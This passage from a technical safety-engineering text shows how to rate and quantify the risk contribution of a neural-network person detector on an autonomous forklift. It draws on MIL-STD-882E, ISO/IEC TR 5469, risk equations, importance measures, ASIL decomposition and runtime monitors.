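3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** Something or someone else has to complete the software's commands, and there are redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. Software that informs critical decisions also belongs here if it has safeguards of this kind.
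4. **Influential.** The software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact.**

Severity has four categories. An accident is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. Marginal accidents cost someone working days, and Negligible ones do not. Engineers look up the two categories and read off a Software Criticality Index:

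| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An index of 1 is the most demanding and requires developers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety testing. At 2 they can leave out the code analysis, and at 3 the design analysis as well. At 4 they only need to do safety-specific testing, and at 5 they don't need to do any of this analysis or testing.

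If developers skip the required work, they have to record the software's contribution to system risk as High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. This procedure applies the "+1" principle by treating unexamined software as risky even if it works well.

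Rating software by its degree of control suits a neural network because engineers can see from the vehicle's design whether a scanner backs up the detector, without knowing anything about the weights. But the matrix ignores evidence that they may have, so the two detectors from the warehouse example, one with a measured miss rate and one with a supplier's promise, get the same index. The military's reason for leaving out probability is also weaker for the forklift than for most software, because engineers can measure the detector's misses on a sample of encounters. It makes sense to use the matrix first, when no figures exist, and to estimate the network's contribution numerically once figures are available.

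The work 882E requires is a bigger problem than its matrix. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) applied 882E to a hypothetical system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages. An image-recognition network takes over navigation as the robot approaches the recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as Catastrophic. They conclude that developers probably cannot complete all the index 1 work for a learned function, because it includes code-level analysis. Unless new analysis techniques appear, they recommend reducing either the severity of the potential accident or the software's degree of control. For a Catastrophic hazard where software controls hardware, the best achievable control category is 3, which leads to index 2. They acknowledge that this is difficult, since a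 learned function is often the only part of a system that processes the data.

Index 2 helps less than it seems to because it still requires an analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what such an analysis means when even the developer has limited understanding of the network. The requirement disappears only at index 3, which for a Catastrophic hazard means software that merely informs an operator.

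882E dates from 2012, and its current issue is the Air Force's amended *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024) told a defence industry conference in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare a successor, MIL-STD-882F, only if the main working group recommended a revision and a Pentagon council approved it. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* lists AI as a topic for 882F and describes how an Army safety office is already adapting its own criteria for control and rigour to AI. 882E was still the reference in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force cited it in *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026).

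### TR 5469 and whether anyone can assure the technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report on functional safety and AI. India has adopted it unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It is guidance and not a set of requirements, and it offers its classification as an example. Engineers classify an AI technology twice, by how the system uses it and by how far known methods can assure it. There are six usage levels, here with possible warehouse examples:

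| Usage level | Where the AI is | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A detector that is the only thing that triggers braking |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, but without automated decisions | A network that checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that helps write the scanner's stopping software |
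| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps write the software for a maintenance display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A detector that changes how often the scanner has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation | A network that counts pallets on its own computer |

The levels leave room for judgement. A diagnostic network at level A2 might be essential to safety or one minor contributor among many, and the evaluation can change accordingly.

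The technology class describes the state of the available methods:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not work, and no known methods fill the gap.

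One component can contain elements of several classes. The ordinary code libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely Class II or III. The combination of usage level and class leads to one of three results:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 or C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements suited to the level | No adequate methods known |
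| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At every level except D, the table also assumes that the AI stops learning before it goes into service.

The older schemes have no equivalent of the technology class. They rest on the assumption that a higher rating calls for more or stricter evidence and that developers can get it if they spend enough money. IEC 61508's entry on AI comes closest to an exception. TR 5469 allows for the possibility that nobody knows how to produce the evidence, however much they spend.

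Experts disagree about which class a neural network belongs to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from classical assurance, which requires a thorough understanding of how critical components behave. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, which points towards Class III for a critical network. Braband and Schäbe's statistical approach points towards Class II. Stating the required failure rate resolves part of the disagreement, because Class II depends on the *necessary* risk reduction. Engineers can show by testing that a detector finds 99 people in 100, but they would find it much harder to show that it misses fewer than one in 200,000. The same network could therefore be Class II in one vehicle and Class III in another.

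The scheme has two weaknesses. It does not account for severity, so a network that could bruise someone may land in the same cell as one that could kill. Engineers therefore also need a SIL or a similar rating. The Class III column is also oddly strict at level C. If a scanner already makes a vehicle acceptably safe, there is still no known route to approval for adding a Class III detector that only reduces the scanner's workload.

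*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) takes a more gradual approach to the same question. It proposes combining the ordinary SIL with the complexity of the AI's task, assessed through the entropy of the inputs (roughly, how varied they are) and the non-determinism of the outputs. The resulting "AI-SIL" guides the choice of development and verification techniques. This method accounts for severity, which TR 5469 does not, but it assumes that suitable techniques exist.

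ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, with the same title as TR 5469. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples of application. That part was a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

### The medical approach

Medical regulators often deal with models that inform a decision but control no hardware. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computer models that support the evaluation of medical devices. It defines model risk as a combination of model influence (how much weight the model's output has in the decision compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong). The higher the model risk, the stronger the evidence must be that the model is credible for that use.

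The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same two factors in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs. In one example, a clinical trial tests a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and a model predicts which participants are at low risk. Those participants go home instead of staying under observation. Influence and consequence are both high because the decision depends only on the model and a mistake could be fatal. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, but staff also measure a sample of vials before release, which reduces the model's influence.

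Influence plays much the same role here as control does in 882E. Both depend on what else could catch the error. But influence is a matter of degree, whereas an 882E assessor has to pick one of five categories, and the choice between two of them is awkward for the forklift.

### Rating the forklift's detector

| Scheme and hazard | Scanner ignored | Scanner counted | Judgement that can change the answer |
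|---|---|---|---|
| 882E, collision | Category 1, index 1 | Category 2, index 1, or category 3, index 2 | Whether one scanner amounts to redundant protection |
| 882E, dropped load | Category 1, index 1 | The same | Whether a falling load could kill someone |
| TR 5469, collision | Level A1, Class II or III | Level C, Class II or III | Whether the scanner is sufficient on its own, and whether known methods can assure the network |

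A detector with a scanner behind it naturally fits category 2, since the scanner is an independent mechanism with time to intervene. But a Catastrophic hazard has the same index in category 2 as in category 1, so counting the scanner would not save the developers any work.

To get to index 2, the developers have to argue for category 3. A strict assessor would reject that category because the vehicle carries out the detector's commands directly, so nothing else completes them, and because a single scanner is not a set of redundant mechanisms. Suppose, though, that the scanner has two internal channels that check each other. A more lenient assessor might then accept category 3, since the scanner can also override any command. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them determines whether the developers must do a code-level analysis that they probably can't perform.

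The argument about how to rate collisions matters less for this forklift because it could also drop its load. The scanner gives no protection against a falling load, so the network is in category 1 for that hazard. If a falling load could kill someone, the index is 1 whatever the assessors decide about collisions. Engineers who rate only the most obvious hazard would miss this. If the worst result of a falling load were a few lost working days, the index for that hazard would be 3.

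Under TR 5469, the scanner makes more of a difference. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand on a safety system. Again using illustrative figures, the scanner might have to act twice an hour with no detector, but only about once in 50 hours with a detector that misses one person in 100. Level C is appropriate only if the scanner alone makes the risk acceptable. If the operator raises the speed until the scanner can no longer stop the vehicle in time, safety depends on the detector again and the level returns to A1. The technology class matters more than the choice between A1 and C, because a Class III detector has no known route to approval at either level.

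### Coarse categories, disagreement and pressure

The categories are wide, so they can hide large differences. Under 882E, an accident that could kill one person and one that could kill a hundred are both Catastrophic. A forklift accident that breaks a worker's leg is Marginal if the leg heals and Critical if the worker is left with a permanent disability, and nobody can know in advance which will happen.

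A wide category can reverse the order of two risks. In the example probabilities that accompany 882E's general risk matrix, "Remote" runs from one in a million to one in a thousand. Suppose one hazard has a 2 in 1,000,000 chance of killing someone, and another has a 900 in 1,000,000 chance of permanently disabling someone. Both are Remote, so the matrix rates the possible death as Serious and the possible disability as Medium, although the disability is 450 times as likely. Few people would consider one death worse than 450 permanent disabilities. A manager with money to fix only one of these hazards would do better to compare the probabilities as well as the severities than to rely on the matrix ratings.

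Different assessors can also reach different ratings, as the two readings of category 3 show. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* notes that the choice of level is much harder to quantify than the failure rates attached to the levels, and that industries make this choice differently. Nagy and Sivapragasam found that companies and government agencies had no consistent process for judging the safety of learned functions. Using one standard to fill gaps in another does not necessarily help. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes applying the automotive standard in military projects because 882E offers little detail on mitigation for each level of risk. But a project can't simply convert an ASIL into an 882E index, because an ASIL depends on exposure and controllability, while the index depends on how much control the software has.

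Disagreement over ratings matters more because errors tend to make the rating too low. A lower rating saves money, and the people who propose it often have a deadline. Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of stakeholders describes the programme manager as accepting safety risk under pressure to meet a military requirement. Under 882E, the manager also decides whether to pay for missing work. The automotive scheme has a similar weakness, because lowering any one score by a step lowers the ASIL by a whole level. Developers could save a great deal of work by arguing that 92% of workers can step aside in time, rather than 88%.

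Nagy and Sivapragasam's advice to reduce the network's control is sound when it leads to a change in the vehicle. Developers who install a second, independent scanner have a case for a lower rating, but if they only rewrite the description of the existing scanner until it fits category 3, the forklift is exactly as dangerous as before. Each time a rating goes down, reviewers can therefore ask what changed in the vehicle. It also helps if two assessors rate the component separately and write down which protective layers they counted. When they disagree, the developers should work to the stricter rating until a design change or new evidence resolves the disagreement.

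## Estimating the network's contribution in numbers

Numerical estimates leave less room for disagreement than judgments such as whether one laser scanner amounts to redundant protection. If engineers know how often people enter the forklift's path and how often each safeguard fails, they can calculate how often the forklift will hit someone and how good the network has to be. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the work is in finding the inputs and deciding how far to trust them.

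### The risk equation

The forklift hits someone only if a person enters its path, the network misses that person, and every protective layer then fails. This gives the basic equation:

harm rate = demand rate × miss probability × probability that every protective layer then fails

The *miss probability* is the probability that the network fails to detect a person on a demand. It refers to whole encounters, not to camera frames. The forklift's figures are again illustrative:

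| Input | Where the value comes from | Forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Demand rate | Counting how often people enter the path, over a long enough trial | 2 per hour |
| Miss probability | Testing the network on recorded or staged encounters | Unknown |
| Scanner fails to stop the vehicle | The manufacturer's data sheet | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Person fails to step aside | Watching workers, or accident and near-miss records | 1 in 10 |
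| Tolerable strike rate | A decision, perhaps based on the record of forklifts with human drivers | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |

The word "then" in the equation means that engineers need the scanner's failure rate in cases where the network has already missed someone. A data sheet gives the scanner's overall failure rate, which is the same only if the scanner and the network fail independently.

With these figures, the strike rate is the network's miss probability multiplied by 0.0002 per hour (2 × 0.001 × 0.1). To keep the strike rate within 0.000001 per hour, the network may miss at most 0.005 of the people it should detect, or one in 200. A network that had to reach SIL 1 with nothing behind it could miss only one in 200,000. The layers behind this network allow a miss probability 1,000 times higher, even though the tolerable strike rate here is a tenth of the SIL 1 limit.

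The detector that engineers tested in this warehouse misses one person in 100. With that detector, the forklift would hit someone twice in a million hours, which is double the tolerable rate. The supplier's detector, at one miss in 10,000, would reduce this to one strike in 50 million hours, if the supplier's figure holds in this building.

The demand rate is easy to overlook because machine-learning developers rarely need it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a French working group from the aviation, rail and car industries, converts errors per image into failures per hour for a pedestrian detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, with an obstacle every minute, the detector fails 0.06 times per hour. In the countryside, with an obstacle every hour, the same detector fails 0.001 times per hour, one-sixtieth as often.

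False detections need a separate calculation because there is no demand when nobody is there to detect. Engineers start instead from the rate of false detections that cause hard braking. Suppose the forklift brakes hard on a false detection once in 50 hours, drops its load in one of every 1,000 of those stops, and someone is in the way of one in 20 dropped loads. It then injures someone once in a million hours. That alone equals the tolerable rate for strikes, so the operator has to decide whether one allowance covers both kinds of accident.

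### When nobody knows the miss probability

Before testing the network, engineers can start by setting the miss probability to 1, as if the network never detected anyone. The forklift would then hit someone 0.0002 times per hour, which is 200 times the tolerable rate. A fleet that runs 100,000 hours a year would have 20 strikes a year instead of the tolerable one every ten years.

Because the result is above the tolerable rate, the developers need some evidence about missed people. They would have needed none if it had been below that rate. With these figures, the scanner alone doesn't make the risk acceptable, so the detector belongs at usage level A1 under TR 5469, not C.

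The next step is to vary the miss probability and see where the conclusion changes.

| Miss probability | Strikes per million hours | Compared with the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 times |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 times |
| 0.01 | 2 | Twice |
| 0.005 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | A fifth |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | A fiftieth |

For this hazard, the forklift passes if the true value is below 0.005. There is little point in arguing about whether the value is 0.001 or 0.0001, since the forklift passes either way. The difference between 0.004 and 0.006 matters a lot because the forklift would fail at 0.006.

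Varying the other inputs also changes the result. If one worker in five fails to step aside, instead of one in ten, the permitted miss probability drops to 0.0025. If the scanner failed on only one demand in 200,000, the forklift would meet its target without any network.

When engineers put test results into the equation, they should use the upper confidence bound on the miss probability, not the measured rate. Suppose they test a third detector on 400 encounters and it misses one person. The measured rate is 0.0025, half of what the equation permits, but a detector that misses one person in 100 on average would do at least this well in about 9% of such tests. The 95% upper confidence bound, roughly the highest miss probability that is still plausible after this result, is about 0.012, which gives more than twice the tolerable strike rate. For the detector with about 200 misses in 20,000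 encounters, the upper bound is about 0.011, barely above the measured 0.01. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the more general recommendation that engineers quantify the uncertainty in any failure probability they estimate, because perception components will occasionally miss objects altogether and data on reliable components is scarce.

A confidence bound allows for luck in the test, but not for differences between the test and the warehouse. An explicit margin can allow for those differences. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, limits how often a model's error may exceed a safety threshold, from 10% where a failure would have minor effects to 1% where it would be catastrophic. Developers subtract a margin from each limit for the drop in performance on new data. If the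 forklift's developers chose a margin of 0.002, the network would have to achieve 0.003 in the test to satisfy a requirement of 0.005. The percentages themselves are less useful because they are not based on a tolerable accident rate. Dalla Corte picked values that a well-trained model could plausibly reach and expects monitors, fallbacks and human oversight to control the remaining risk.

Statistical learning theory also provides margins, but they are usually far too wide. Delseny and colleagues estimate that one classic theorem would require about 10¹⁵ training examples to guarantee a margin of 0.00001 for a typical deep network.

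Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and that a statistical tool then compute an upper bound on the network's actual failure probability. The tool needs no access to the network's weights. It takes an input the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the tool can calculate how often the network would misclassify such copies. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where an exact count is possible, its results were within 1% of the true values.

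This is a useful bound on sensitivity to small disturbances, such as image noise, but it doesn't bound the probability that the forklift fails to detect a worker. The tool starts from inputs that the network gets right, so a worker whom the network never detects would not affect the result.

### Importance measures

Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear plants use standard measures of how much a single component matters. Three of them are common:

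- Birnbaum importance is the harm rate if the component always failed, minus the harm rate if it never failed.
- Risk achievement worth is the harm rate if the component always failed, divided by the present harm rate.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present harm rate that comes from accidents in which the component's failure plays a part.

Birnbaum importance suits a neural network best because engineers can calculate it without knowing how reliable the network is. The forklift would have 200 strikes per million hours if its network always failed and none if it never failed, so the network's importance is 200 strikes per million hours. An error of 0.001 in the network's estimated miss probability therefore changes the estimated strike rate by 0.2 per million hours. If the network just meets its requirement of 0.005, the scanner's importance is 1,000 and that of the worker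 stepping aside is 10. It would therefore make little sense to spend a year studying the network without also checking the figures in the scanner's data sheet.

Risk achievement worth depends on the network's present performance. It is 200 for a network that misses one person in 200, and 10,000 for one that misses one in 10,000. A better network thus gets a higher score. This is reasonable, because an operator who believes that a network misses almost nobody relies on it more heavily and has more to lose if that belief is wrong.

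Fussell-Vesely importance comes closest to the everyday idea of a share of the risk. For the forklift, it is 100% each for the network, the scanner and the worker, because every strike requires all three to fail. The shares don't add up to 100%, so engineers can't use them to divide the risk among components. The measure also depends on risks unrelated to the network. If brake failures caused another strike per million hours, the network's importance would fall to 50%, even though the network would be as dangerous as before.

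### Charging the model's errors to the failure budget

The risk equation treats the network as one term in a product. Braband and Schäbe, who would assign part of an integrity level's failure budget to the model, examine that term in more detail. In their deliberately simple example, a system sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value, which follows one normal distribution for left objects and another for right ones. The system classifies anything above a threshold as right.

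If the developers knew both distributions exactly, they could calculate the probability α that a left object falls above the threshold, the error treated as dangerous. In practice they must estimate each mean and spread from a sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace the estimates with confidence limits on the unfavourable side, which makes α larger. Each limit still has a probability γ of being wrong. Because α depends on two limits, one for the mean and one for the spread, Braband and Schäbe assign the model a dangerous-error probability of α + 2γ.

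At SIL 1, the system may fail on at most 0.1 of demands. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the model. They then set α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125, so that α + 2γ equals the model's 0.05.

The new idea is that the developers' doubt uses up part of the budget. For the forklift, with a budget of 0.005 and only one quantity to estimate, the engineers could allow 0.004 for misses and 0.001 for the chance that their upper bound is wrong. They would then need a bound at 99.9% confidence. The usual 95% would be too low, because a 5% chance of being wrong is ten times the whole budget.

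The rule is stricter than it needs to be because it treats a wrong bound as if the network then missed everyone, when its miss probability would probably be only slightly above the bound. The rule also requires engineers to treat γ as a degree of belief about the true value. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that this is a Bayesian reading and not the usual meaning of a confidence limit. Delseny and colleagues also favour the Bayesian reading for rare events, but want every assessment to state which reading it uses.

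A more serious limitation is that Braband and Schäbe know the true distributions in their example because they invented them, whereas nobody knows the distribution of warehouse images. They call the example academic for this reason and offer two ways to avoid the calculation. One is to use AI only where its errors have no critical consequences. The other is to have a simple conventional system, built to the required SIL, check every dangerous decision and block it if necessary. The forklift's scanner resembles such a system, but the result with a miss probability of 1 shows that it isn't reliable enough on its own.

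### From a system target to a learned component

Braband and Schäbe end with a challenge to produce an acceptable safety argument for a classifier, given only its training data, a set of points on a plane sorted into two classes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) worked on a very similar challenge from Siemens Mobility, Braband's employer, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They used it to test a method that starts from the safety target of a whole system and works down to the measured reliability of one learned component.

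The method starts with a hazard and operability study, in which experts go through the data flows with guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value". Engineers turn the results into chains of events, each leading from a cause to an accident, and join the chains into a fault tree. They then work down from the tolerable accident probability at the top of the tree and look for a practical set of failure probabilities at the bottom, including one for the learned component. To do this, they try different values and check how sensitive the result is to each. If the component can't meet its figure, they retrain it or change other parts of the system.

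Pai's system for detecting No Entry signs shows such a breakdown with real numbers. Pilots also look for the signs, so a malfunction of the alert counts as minor and may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree leaves an allowance of 4 in 10,000 flights for signs that the network fails to confirm. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the allowance to 2 in 10,000 per sign. Under the six-in-twelve rule, and assuming independent misses, the binomial formula shows that the system just meets this target when the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. At Pai's limit of 10%, the formula gives about 5 failures per 100,000 signs, a quarter of the allowance.

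Dong and colleagues go on to check whether a trained classifier meets its figure. They estimate λ, the probability that it misclassifies a random input, by dividing all possible inputs into small cells and adding up the results:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ₁ is the probability of an error within the first cell, and Op₁ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. Together, the Op values describe the *operational profile*, meaning how often each situation occurs in use. Errors in common situations therefore count for more than errors in rare ones.

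In the Siemens challenge, the points lie in a square with sides of length 1. Points of different classes are never closer than about 0.004, so Dong and colleagues used a grid of 250 × 250 cells, each small enough to contain only one class. They estimated the operational profile from the density of the data and the errors by testing random points in each cell. The classifier misclassified 1.8% of the ordinary test points. They estimated λ at 0.004891, little more than a quarter of the test error rate, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899.

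One reason to be wary of this result is that some cells contain no labelled points, and for these the method takes the classifier's most frequent answer as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right, which could explain part of the gap between λ and the test error. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption is strong for a model that performs very badly in some regions.

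The upper bound also looks too low. The paper's results table lists a variance of 0.000004, which gives a bound of about 0.0088 under the paper's formula. The published bound of 0.0049 fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If this were the forklift's detector, it would pass with the published bound but fail with the recalculated one.

A complete grid over the space of possible images would have far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and examine a random sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that uses an object-detection neural network to inspect pipes and other equipment. In their hazard study, they found that misclassification could lead to erratic navigation, collisions and failed inspections, and their fault tree included it as a possible cause of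 failing to keep a safe distance. The estimated error probability settled as they sampled more cells, and it fell when they trained the network to resist small disturbances.

But the case study never derived a numerical requirement for the network. The researchers wanted to base the target on the record of human divers and remote operators but found too little data. The case study shows how to build the fault tree and estimate the network's errors, but not whether the network is good enough. It also covers only the network's choice of label. Errors in position and timing, which can be just as dangerous for a forklift, would need separate measures.

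In a further trial, on a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training against disturbances cut the network's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that such training can make a network less reliable overall.

### Model uncertainty and engineering faults

A forklift can also miss people because of an ordinary mistake, such as code that swaps two coordinates or drops images when the computer is busy. Delseny and colleagues compare the two sources of risk to work out where developers should put their effort. They distinguish three cases by how the model's error level compares with the acceptable risk:

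| Model's errors | What developers should do | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| Far above the acceptable level | Add protection that is independent of the model | Either detector with no scanner and no chance to step aside, where the limit is one miss in 2 million |
| About the same | Control both sources and keep their total within the limit | The detector tested in the warehouse, at 0.01 against a limit of 0.005 |
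| Far below the acceptable level | Follow the existing standards, since engineering faults dominate | The supplier's detector, at 0.0001 against the same limit, if the figure holds |

Delseny and colleagues consider reducing engineering faults irrelevant when the model's errors are far above the limit, because a perfectly coded detector would still miss too many people. Railways have a similar problem with detecting obstacles on the track. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, they do not currently use AI for such safety-critical detection, because lives depend on it and it requires a high integrity level.

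At the other extreme, improving the model brings little benefit. Suppose a software fault makes the forklift ignore one correct detection in 500. The fault would then cause 20 times as many missed people as the supplier's detector does, so the developers would do better to look for the fault than to collect more training images.

The comparison is a sensible guide, but one side of it is hard to estimate because existing standards don't state how many faults will remain after the required work.

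### What the number leaves out

A measured miss probability applies only to situations like those in the test. Delseny and colleagues illustrate this with the black swan, since someone who has never seen one can't say how likely it is, or even that it is possible. Suppose one in 100 of the forklift's encounters with people takes place in a situation that nobody included in the tests, such as behind a newly installed plastic curtain, and the network misses everyone there. This adds 0.01 to the miss probability, which is twice the permitted total even if the network misses no one elsewhere.

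No formula can supply the missing probability. Delseny and colleagues write that safety engineers usually deal with this problem by choosing pessimistic values, limiting their claims to foreseeable conditions, analysing the same system by several methods, and revising the analysis after incidents. An engineer who calculates a permitted miss probability of 0.005 might therefore require 0.002, while admitting that the size of the reduction is a judgement.

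Correlated errors cause a different problem. If the network always misses one particular worker, who accounts for one encounter in 200, and never misses anyone else, its miss probability is exactly 0.005. The forklift meets its target on average, but that worker has no protection from the network and faces 200 times the average risk at each encounter. Test results can also be misleading if the test repeatedly uses the same few people, since 400 encounters with ten workers provide much less information than 400 encounters with different people. Errors can also coincide across layers, for example when dust covers both the camera and the scanner, and the product in the risk equation would then be too low.

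Finally, the demand rate can be wrong even if the network performs exactly as it did in the tests. Two encounters per hour might be right for a quiet month, but if the warehouse hires temporary staff before Christmas and the rate rises to ten, the permitted miss probability falls from 0.005 to 0.001. The forklift's log can help engineers estimate the rate, because it can record every time the network reports a person or the scanner stops the vehicle. False detections inflate this count. That is harmless when engineers use the count as the demand rate, because it makes the requirement stricter. But if they also divide the scanner's stops by the count to estimate the miss probability, the estimate will be too low.

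## Reducing the network's contribution through system design

By the risk equation, the forklift's network can be allowed to miss one person in 200 (0.005) if the scanner backs it up, but only one in 200,000 (0.000005) if there is no scanner. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below some value, the number of trials engineers need without a failure is roughly three divided by that value. They would therefore need 600 encounters without a miss if the scanner is present and 600,000 if it is not. A fleet that runs 100,000 hours a year would take three years to collect 600,000 encounters, and a single miss would mean that number was no longer enough.

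Suppose the operator buys a second scanner instead. If one in 20 failures of either scanner also disables the other, both fail on about one demand in 20,000, and the system can meet the collision target even if the network misses one person in ten. The detector engineers have already tested in this warehouse misses one in 100, so it would meet the target easily without new training images.

TR 5469, as adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, also favors an architecture that tolerates a failure over improving the quality of the AI alone. Such an architecture shifts the need for evidence to other parts of the system, which are often easier to assure than a network.

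| Design change | Forklift example | What engineers must now assure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent conventional safety function | The laser scanner | Its failure rate, the stopping distance and its independence from the network |
| Limits on the network's outputs | A cap on how hard the network can brake | The cap, and that gentler braking still begins early enough |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Slowing down when images look unlike the training data | The share of unfamiliar images it catches, and the response |
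| Second, diverse channel | A thermal camera with its own software | How often both channels miss the same person |
| Narrower operating domain | Gates that keep people out of some aisles | That people and vehicles keep to the limits |
| Human review | A supervisor who watches the camera images | That the supervisor notices in time and can act |

### A conventional safety function, and splitting an integrity level

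A laser scanner only measures distance, so nobody has to define what a person looks like. But the failure rate in its data sheet applies only to objects in its beam, not to the brakes. Engineers still have to measure how far a loaded forklift travels before it stops on a dusty floor, and limit its speed accordingly. They need to know which people the scanner can't detect, such as someone lying below its beam. They also have to show that the network can't interfere, for example by muting the scanner or delaying its signal to the brakes.

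ISO 26262 has a formal rule for this kind of redundancy, known as ASIL decomposition. Developers give the same safety requirement to two redundant parts, each of which may then have a lower level than the original. If ordinary quality management (QM) counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels add up to the old one:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
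| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

Each part must be able to meet the safety requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Developers therefore look for failures that could spread from one part to the other and for *common-cause failures*, in which both parts fail for the same reason. Two copies of the same program aren't sufficiently independent, because they contain the same mistakes. Splitting a level doesn't relax the targets for random hardware failures, and developers still have to integrate and test the combined parts at the original level.

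If the forklift were a car and its collision hazard had level D, the developers could assign D to the scanner and QM to the network. This is probably the most attractive split, because assigning B to both would require them to try to apply the methods for level B to a neural network. However, the levels govern how rigorously developers work, not how often the parts fail, so even at QM the network has to meet its limit of one miss in 200.

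### Monitors on outputs and inputs

Unlike a scanner, which protects people whatever the network does, a monitor only checks the network's inputs or outputs and intervenes if they look unsafe. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that monitors go by many names, including safety kernels, safety bags and emergency layers.

The simplest way to reduce the network's contribution is to limit what it can command. Suppose the forklift's loads stay in place at a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, but some fall at 1. If the developers cap the network's braking at 0.5, a false detection can no longer make a load fall and endanger people nearby. But the forklift then needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, instead of the 2 metres it needs when braking at 1 metre per second squared. The network must therefore detect people from farther away, and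 engineers have to measure its miss probability again at that distance. The scanner can still brake hard in an emergency.

Limits that are too tight defeat the purpose of the network. TR 5469 warns that the system then merely imitates its limiter. In a moving machine, the limiter must also intervene before momentum makes the danger unavoidable.

Such a cap does not help when the network misses a person. A monitor can flag an empty output as wrong only if it has its own way of detecting people.

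Monitoring the inputs can help if the network misses people because the images are unlike its training data. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three reasons why a model may be out of its depth, with a European traffic-sign detector as the example:

- A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the system was designed for.
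- A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data contained too few examples.
- Another sign was in the training data, but the model failed to learn it.

A monitor that compares images with the training data could easily overlook the last problem, since it would find the sign familiar.

Images are also hard to compare because they contain so much data. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that a colour image of only 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Monitors therefore reduce each image to a few measurements, such as brightness and contrast, or to a short code that another network learns. Unusual measurements indicate an unusual image, but a monitor can miss an unusual image whose measurements are ordinary. Correcting the image first doesn't solve this, because a dark image brightened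 enough to pass the brightness check can still contain less information than one taken in good light.

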